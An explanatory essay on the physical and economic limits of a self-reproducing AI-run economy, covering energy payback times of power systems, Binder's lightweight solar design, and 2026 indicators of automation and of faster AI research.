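Flies and rats eat food that other organisms have made, so they are a little like von Neumann's machine in its sea of parts. Duckweed and algae are a fairer comparison, because they build themselves from water, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals, using light. They show that fast copying from simple materials is physically possible. Even faster copying may be possible, since evolution may not have found the fastest design.

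But these organisms avoid most of what makes an economy slow to copy. An algal cell gets its light and nutrients from the water around it and moves materials only a tiny distance, while an economy has to move ore, steel and electricity over hundreds of kilometers. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, Binder notes that algae cannot generate electricity, form large stable structures or carry energy over long distances, so nothing like them could power an economy. Organisms that make strong, durable structures grow much more slowly. For example, a tree takes decades to produce a beam that can hold up a roof.

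Living things also grow fast only while they have enough food and space. One square meter of duckweed would cover all the world's oceans in little more than three months if it kept doubling every two days, but it runs out of nutrients, light or room first. A machine economy could open new mines and build new power plants, but its mining and power equipment would then have to multiply as well.

A better comparison is therefore with the whole system that keeps an organism supplied. Freitas and Gilbreath's report describes an industrial nation as a self-replicating "organism" of people and machines. Such a nation is the only known machine-building system that makes all its own parts, at least if it can trade with other nations. Assuming that machines replaced the people and production methods stayed the same, the input–output tables gave a doubling time of several months to somewhat more than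 a year.

Individual products are a poor guide to this rate. Davidson and Hadshar point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years, while the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Like a single factory, each of these industries could rely on suppliers that did not have to double with it.

To double in a week, an economy would have to speed up nearly everything it needs to copy itself. Suppose it now doubles every year, and new technology lets 90% of its capital reproduce 52 times as fast while the other 10% stays as slow as before. If the mix of capital stays the same, the economy doubles in about six weeks, or about 16 weeks if 30% stays slow. Replacing the slow equipment with something faster to build would shorten these times, where a substitute exists. Smelters, chip plants and power lines are the hardest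 to replace, because they don't shrink well and have no close counterpart in fast-growing organisms.

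## Physical limits on how fast a power system can rebuild itself

Every machine takes energy to build, including the machines that supply energy. The energy payback time of a power system is how long it takes to produce as much energy as went into building it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day, its energy payback time is ten days.

Suppose an economy gets all its energy from such panels and uses all of it to build more. Each day the panels produce enough energy to add a tenth to their number. In general, with an energy payback time of T, the power system can grow at a rate of at most

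g = 1/T

A system with a payback time of one year therefore cannot grow faster than 100% a year, compounded continuously, or double in less than about eight months. This limit applies even if labor, factories and everything else are free. If the economy also needs energy for other purposes, growth is slower.

For years, the solar industry grew faster than this limit allows. *Re-assessment of net energy production and greenhouse gas emissions avoidance* (Louwen, van Sark and colleagues, 2016) reports that installed solar capacity grew by an average of 45% a year from 1975 to 2015. To supply its own energy at that pace, the industry would have needed a payback time below 2.7 years, but in 1992 it was around five. According to pv magazine's *New research suggests PV industry is a net electricity producer* (2013), the industry was still using 75% more energy in about 2008 than its panels produced.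 Michael Dale, one of the researchers behind that figure, explains in Industrial Info's *Inside Power* that companies were installing new panels before the previous ones had generated as much energy as it took to make them. Other power plants made up the difference, which they could not do in an economy that ran entirely on solar power.

The energy payback time of solar panels is now about one year, depending on location, partly because panels contain less silicon per watt (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026, *Photovoltaics Report*). Louwen and colleagues found that each doubling of installed capacity reduced the energy needed to make a panel by 12–13%. At that rate, cutting the payback time from one year to ten days would take about 27 doublings, so a payback that short would require a very different kind of panel.

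### The slowest industry to reproduce

In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates a similar payback time for each industry in the American input–output tables: the time an industry's capital takes to produce enough of the industry's own product to replace that capital, including what suppliers use. Replacing a steel mill, for example, takes steel for the mill itself and for the machines that make its equipment. Binder assumes that robots and computers do all the work, plants run wartime hours and nobody needs offices.

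| Industry | Payback time with today's energy sources | Payback time if solar electricity replaces fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 30 days | 572 days |
| Oil and gas | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| **g\* of the whole economy** | **1.15 a year** | **0.48 a year** |

(The 1.15 is higher than the 0.88 that Binder gives elsewhere for similar assumptions, apparently because it leaves out construction delays.)

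Today the power industry needs little electricity to expand, because the makers of its steel and concrete burn coal and gas. In the electrified economy they use electricity instead, and a solar farm also needs more equipment than a gas plant for the same output. With present technology, a solar farm takes about 1.6 years to generate the energy used to build it, which limits growth to 0.64 a year. Every other industry in the table can grow much faster.

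### The least energy that a material needs

Better technology could shorten this payback time by using less material or by making each kilogram with less energy. Thermodynamics sets a firm limit on the energy savings. Most metals occur in ores combined with oxygen or sulfur, and separating iron or aluminum from oxygen takes a minimum amount of energy whatever the process. Chemists can calculate this minimum, the Gibbs free energy of the change, from standard tables. It is about 7 MJ per kilogram for steel and 29 MJ for aluminum, and between a few MJ and a few tens of MJ for most of the 123 materials Binder checked.

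The best steel and aluminum plants use only about twice the minimum energy, and this ratio has barely changed in decades. Aluminum smelters still lose about half their energy as heat, according to *Recent Research in the Field of Smelting Cell Energy Balance*, even though their owners have had strong reasons to save it. Steelmakers have too, since energy makes up about a third of the cost of crude steel. *Industry 1.61803* estimates that industry could still cut its energy use per unit of output by no more than about 27%, and at high cost.

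The energy used to make some materials is much further above the theoretical minimum, but that doesn't make it easier to reduce. Copper's minimum is below zero because its sulfide ores release energy when they react with oxygen, but mines have to dig and crush about 200 tons of rock for each ton of copper. Saving energy also tends to require more equipment, such as heat exchangers, which takes energy to build.

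If every material in Binder's solar power system could be made with the minimum possible energy, the payback time would fall by a factor of three to four. Using less material can shorten it much further. Binder's panel weighs 100 grams per square meter, while an ordinary glass-covered panel weighs more than ten kilograms per square meter.

### A solar system built to last one year

Binder chose solar power because fossil fuels are finite and heat the climate, while nuclear plants are large and slow to build. His panel is a plastic film, like the sheeting farmers lay over soil, that machines would unroll on the ground and staple down. The film contains two layers of perovskite, crystals that absorb light so well that each layer needs to be only half a thousandth of a millimeter thick. About half the energy for making the film goes into the plastic and 7% into the perovskite.

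A square meter of solar film takes about 4.1 MJ to make. In a sunny place, it receives an average of 200 watts of sunlight over day and night and converts a quarter of that into electricity. Dust, heat and other losses reduce the output by a fifth, to 40 watts. At that rate, it takes about 28 hours to generate the energy used to make the film alone.

Today's panels are heavy largely because they have to survive outdoors for decades. Binder's components have to last only one year, which is enough if the system doubles every few weeks, because almost all of it is then new. Even if growth stopped, replacing everything once a year would take only about 3% of the energy produced, given an energy payback time of ten days.

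Most of the energy needed to build the system goes into the equipment that delivers the power. Bare aluminum lines on steel towers would carry it at 500,000 volts, because a higher voltage allows thinner wires. Every kilometer still needs about 16 grams of line and tower per kilowatt, so building a 1,000 km line alone uses as much energy as the line delivers in about five days.

The design stores electricity for the night in iron–air batteries. Charging turns iron ore into metallic iron, and the iron releases energy as it rusts again. These batteries return only about 55% of the electricity put into them, compared with 85–90% for lithium-ion batteries, but producing the materials for lithium-ion batteries takes roughly ten times as much energy for the same storage.

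The table gives the energy payback time of the complete system.

| Distance from panels to users | Without storage | With storage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.7 days | 4.3 days |
| 100 km | 2.7 days | 4.8 days |
| 500 km | 6.7 days | 7.2 days |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 days | 10.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 43.1 days | 28.4 days |

Batteries reduce the total over long distances because they even out the flow of power. A line without storage has to carry the midday peak and sits idle at night, so it needs about 2.5 times as much aluminum to deliver the same average power with the same losses.

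More exotic technology would face much the same limits. Binder points out that even very small self-copying machines would need wires and batteries if they moved power across a country and worked at night. But if they used the power where they collected it, he cannot rule out doubling times of several days.

### Adding delays and factories

With a payback time of 10.4 days, the power system could double in 7.2 days if materials became working equipment immediately. But the energy used to smelt aluminum for a power line yields nothing until the finished line carries power. Energy used τ days before the system starts working is equivalent to e^(gτ) times as much energy used on the day it starts, because the same energy invested elsewhere at growth rate g would have grown by that factor in the meantime.

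Binder assumes that robots pass materials straight from one step to the next and that all the plants are in the same place. The average delay is then only 2.4 days, much of it spent waiting for sunrise after installation. The growth rate per day has to satisfy

g × 10.4 × e^(2.4·g) = 1

This gives 0.08 a day, and the doubling time rises to 8.7 days.

The factories make a larger difference. Binder gives the example of an aluminum smelting cell that takes 2.6 million MJ to build. The cell makes about 810 tons of aluminum a year, using about 62 million MJ. After 16 days, it has used as much energy to make aluminum as it took to build. Spread over a year's output, the energy used to build the cell adds only about 4% to the energy needed for each kilogram.

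As with robot factories, faster growth means that the average cell is younger, so the energy used to build it is spread over less aluminum. If the economy doubles every 13 days, the average cell is only 19 days old, and building cells adds more than 80% to the energy needed to make the aluminum.

Binder made similar estimates for 36 kinds of plant. Together they raise the payback time of the 1,000-km system with storage from 10.4 days to 10.4 + 154·g, where g is again the growth rate per day. The limit becomes

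g × (10.4 + 154·g) = 1

The solution is a growth rate of 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. At that rate, the factories add about eight days to the payback time. In an economy growing at 0.5 a year, they would add only about five hours.

Factories also take time to build, usually two to three weeks in Binder's estimates. The hottest plants need up to five weeks, because their linings crack if they warm up too quickly. With these delays included, the system doubles in 16 days. The table compares the four designs he worked out in full.

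| Design | Doubling time from payback alone | With supply delays | With factories but no delays | With factories and all delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km, no storage | 1.2 days | 2.3 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| 0 km, storage | 3.0 days | 4.7 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km, no storage | 8.5 days | 9.7 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km, storage | 7.2 days | 8.7 days | 13 days | 16 days |

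None of these figures includes time in transit. Binder finds that even if materials spent twelve days in transport or waiting at every link in the supply chain, doubling times would be between about ten days and a month. The result also doesn't depend much on his lightweight factories. With the amount of capital that American industry uses today, the 1,000-km system with storage would double in 32 days instead of 13, not counting delays.

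### A limit on one industry

A power system that could double in 16 days would not be enough to make the whole economy double that fast. By their own payback times, today's steel mills could double in about 13 days and machine-tool makers in about 20, yet the whole economy needs seven months. Each payback time counts only the industry's own product, but a steel mill also needs buildings, machines and power. In Binder's input–output model, making energy free raises g\* only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, a doubling time of five and a half months. For the economy to double in weeks, most other industries would have to speed up too.

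Binder expects mining and smelting to manage this. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and computer chips, which have long supply chains and are hard to analyze from physical principles. His own design suggests chips could be a problem. The plant that makes simple silicon switches for its power equipment takes 151 days to process as much energy as went into building it, almost ten times as long as the aluminum cell. Binder also had to reject better switches made of silicon carbide because the crystals grow too slowly. AI processors need far more complicated plants than either kind of switch.

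Some of the technology is also unproven. Laboratories have made small perovskite cells of the required type with 28% efficiency, so 25% for a whole panel is ambitious but possible. The film's low weight is a more speculative assumption. *Green solvents, materials, and lead-free semiconductors for sustainable fabrication* cites an energy payback time of 0.3–0.4 years for perovskite panels, about a hundred times that of Binder's film, probably because those panels still use glass. The paper also gives them a lifetime of one to five years, which would be long enough. The catalyst in the batteries has so far lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, far less than the 8,760 hours in a year. A simpler catalyst would work, but it would lower the batteries' efficiency to about 50%.

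No one has built any of this, and an AI model, Claude, did much of the engineering. It helped design the solar power system, worked out the lightest plant for each step and estimated how long each would take to build. Binder argues that a payback time of roughly ten days is fairly robust because the energy is spread over many materials, so a mistake about one matters little, but that would not help if Claude was too optimistic about all of them. Even if every component and factory took ten times as much energy, though, the system could double in about 81 days, not counting delays, compared with 13 months for present solar technology. The estimate is cautious in one respect, because Binder's figures for materials count the energy in the fuel burned to generate electricity, not just the electricity itself.

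The assumed delays are harder to believe. Binder allows a day and a half to put up and test a section of power line. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* reports that high-voltage lines routinely take seven to ten years or more, including permits and lawsuits, and that large transformers take two to four years to arrive. Robots could speed up manufacturing, but not necessarily the legal process. If equipment and factories each became useful an average of one year after the economy used the energy to build them, the doubling time would rise from 16 days to between three and four months.

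Growth at full speed would also not last long. Starting from the world's present power use, the system would cover all the land on Earth in about four and a half months. Unless engineers found substitutes, it would run short of known reserves of iodine and cesium well before then.

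## What economic statistics show so far

Official statistics can show whether companies are starting to make machines with less human work. If companies were doing this, owners of capital would receive a growing share of income, and output per hour of work would rise faster, most of all in the industries that make capital goods. The statistics can't yet show how fast a self-reproducing factory or power system would multiply, because nobody has built one.

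Capital has not yet reproduced itself without labor on any large scale. Trammell and Patel point out that capital's share of income in developed countries has stayed between 20% and 40%. If capital could already reproduce without labor, each improvement in technology would let it multiply faster and could permanently raise the growth rate, yet growth in the richest countries has been roughly steady for centuries. Inventors also work mainly on saving labor, which suggests that labor is scarce. By contrast, in an economy with 100 workers and 1,000 robots that do the same work, making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% more efficient.

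### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed tests for whether an economy is nearing a point after which better computers and AI make growth rise rapidly. He expects capital's share of income to rise, capital to grow faster than output, and productivity growth to speed up before that point. His other tests measure how easily capital can replace labor, how much of the capital stock consists of computers and software, and how much productivity growth the national accounts miss.

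Capital's share of income is a useful sign because whether it rises or falls as capital per worker grows depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. Suppose capital earns a third of income and the number of machines per worker quadruples. Capital's share rises to 50% if the elasticity is 2, stays at a third if it is 1, and falls to 11% if it is 0.5.

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. He wrote before ChatGPT's release, so this result is now mainly of historical interest.

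The test for faster capital growth is also hard to interpret. The capital–output ratio might rise at first, if companies built many machines before automation raised output much. Once machines did most of the work, the ratio would have to fall far below today's level for growth to become explosive at an ordinary savings rate. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* leaves this test out for that reason. It keeps the tests of productivity growth, capital's share and information capital, and adds others for a total of twelve indicators.

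### Capital's share along the supply chain

The network-adjusted capital share is the addition that comes closest to measuring self-reproduction. It is the part of each dollar spent on a good that ultimately pays for capital rather than labor, across the good's whole supply chain.

Suppose a robot sells for $100. The robot maker pays $30 in wages, keeps $20 for the owners of its plant and spends $50 on parts. The parts maker, which buys nothing from anyone else, pays $20 of that in wages and keeps $30 for its owners. The table shows what happens if the robot maker automates its plant, and then if the parts maker does too, while prices stay the same.

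| Where the $100 goes | No automation | Robot plant automated | Both plants automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot maker's workers | $30 | $0 | $0 |
| Robot maker's owners | $20 | $50 | $50 |
| Parts maker's workers | $20 | $20 | $0 |
| Parts maker's owners | $30 | $30 | $50 |
| **Network-adjusted capital share** | **50%** | **80%** | **100%** |

In the middle column, nobody works at the robot plant, but doubling robot output would still require twice as many people making parts. The whole chain can expand without labor only at 100%, a condition the Stanford Digital Economy Lab calls a full self-replication loop.

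A capital share of 100% would not guarantee fast growth, because the machines might take decades to earn back their cost. The share can also rise without automation. If the robot maker in the first column doubled its price and kept the extra $100 as profit, the capital share would rise from 50% to 75% even though the same people were doing the same work.

In the lab's latest readings, the share for electronics manufacturing, which includes chips, is flat or slightly decreasing. The highest share in any sector is also flat and below its peak from earlier this century, so no sector, including machinery, is setting a record. Machinery's share could still be rising from a low level without affecting either figure, because the second tracks only the sector with the highest share.

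### Twelve indicators in July 2026

As of July 1, 2026, the lab had seen no decisive evidence of an economic transformation. For each indicator, the lab's researchers estimate the trend up to 2019 and the usual fluctuations around it. They then calculate the range where the indicator would probably fall if the trend had stopped at its 2010 level. A value in the top fifth of that range counts as mild evidence, and one in the top twentieth counts as strong evidence.

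| Reading | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business capital |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, in output per hour, in total factor productivity and in energy use; both network-adjusted capital shares |

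Six of the twelve indicators are in the top two rows. If nothing had changed since 2010, chance would put two or three there on average. But an indicator can also end up there by continuing a long upward trend that began before 2010, as both strong readings do. These two readings are consistent with slow automation over decades but don't show that anything sped up when AI improved.

The neutral readings on output and productivity matter more, because automation is supposed to increase both. Normal growth in energy use is weaker evidence against an early start, since in Binder's simulation energy takes years to double, while machinery and metals double within months.

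Real interest rates, measured by yields on ten-year inflation-protected government bonds, are elevated but not clearly outside their historical range. Expectations of explosive growth would raise them, but so would heavy government borrowing or an ordinary investment boom.

### Output per hour and workers' pay

American output per hour of work rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Output per person has grown at a similar rate, 2% a year, for 150 years.

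Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in that quarter, which implies a rate of only about 1.6% in the three quarters before. One good quarter is weak evidence of a new trend. In manufacturing, which would have to build the machines, productivity grew at a rate of just 0.3%.

Workers' share of income has changed more. Pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which they made up less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates labor's share differently. Its measure was 52.8% in the second quarter, down from 63.9% in early 2000 and the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to Crosby's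 *A new low for American workers* (2026).

Labor's share is falling, as the theory predicts, but the decline began long before AI could do much work. It has averaged about 0.4 percentage points a year since 2000, and at that pace the share would take about 125 years to reach zero. The latest fall was faster, at 0.9 points in one quarter, though quarterly figures fluctuate and the bureau may revise them.

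A lower labor share also doesn't have to mean that machines are replacing people. Corporate profits are at a record share of income, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and companies can earn more by charging higher prices. The draft wiki page *Most of the modern rise in the capital share is land* attributes most of the shift to land values, but it also summarizes research by Simcha Barkai, who found that in American nonfinancial corporations, labor's share fell and so did the share needed to give investors a normal return on their capital. Pure profits, which Barkai attributes to market power, rose to make up the difference. Neither land rents nor market power helps an economy build machines without workers.

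Trammell and Patel note that labor's share of income might even rise if AI made most work very cheap but some tasks still needed human workers, because people would spend more of their income on those tasks. A falling labor share is therefore not enough to show that capital is reproducing itself, and we shouldn't expect the share to fall at every stage on the way there.

### An investment boom

Building data centers adds to GDP even if AI has not yet made production more efficient, so an investment boom can speed up growth without capital reproducing itself. Today, workers in other industries make the chips, transformers and buildings for data centers. An AI company might eventually pay for all its new chips out of its revenue, but people would still be making those chips, so this would only show that the investment was profitable.

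Fast growth in a small sector is also poor evidence. The table shows a sector that starts with capital worth 1 and receives another 1 each year from the rest of the economy. It compares capital that makes no more capital with capital that also reproduces itself at a rate of 50% a year, ignoring wear.

| | Capital makes no more capital | Capital also multiplies at 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
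| Second doubling | 2.0 years | 0.8 years |
| Third doubling | 4.0 years | 1.0 year |
| Fourth doubling | 8.0 years | 1.2 years |

The difference is small at first and becomes obvious only when the sector is large compared with the support it receives. If that support keeps growing, even the first kind of capital can keep doubling quickly. Companies have kept spending more on AI computing power, which could explain why the world's total has doubled every seven months since 2022. Growing support could also explain why shipments of humanoid robots rose about fivefold in a year, though from a very low level. The world's total stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

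Part of the spending also just replaces capital that has worn out or become obsolete. Poleg's *Three Speeds of the Intangible Economy* calculates that intellectual property, which includes software and research, made up 40.5% of American business investment in 2024. It accounted for 41.5% of depreciation but only 15.1% of the capital stock, so it loses value about four times as fast as equipment and buildings. AI chips also lose value quickly. A boom in short-lived capital raises GDP while it lasts, but much of the spending has to be repeated just to keep the stock from shrinking.

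### Faster progress in AI research

The evidence of acceleration is much stronger for AI research than for the economy. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's internal record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text.

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026), so a lower loss is better. OpenAI's values include about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). At those losses, the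 typical probability given to the correct token is 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

The evaluation organization METR analyzed 13 OpenAI models that the company had tested on its own unpublished code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. At the new rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months instead of almost three years. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.70.

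AI may be contributing to this. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. It also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as the historical trend, though METR did not rule out other explanations.

OpenAI's record could also have an explanation other than a feedback loop. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, both the slow period and the fast one were abnormal. Over the whole record, METR's two lines fall by an average of about 0.05 a year, which is roughly twice the earlier rate instead of seven times.

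Loss also understates progress during the slow period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from later stages of training. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. Progress in overall ability has therefore probably accelerated less than progress in loss. Mowshowitz adds that the test set is small and that the curve's shape could be partly an artifact of measurement, though he doubts it.

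Kaplan (2026) has since published Anthropic's own record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and loss falls over time there too. But no such record can be converted into a figure for economic growth. Raschka points out that loss measures prediction, not success at tasks, and a better prediction of OpenAI's code has no fixed value in goods or services. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027. Their effect on output would depend on which jobs AI could then take over and how quickly companies built the equipment to go with it.
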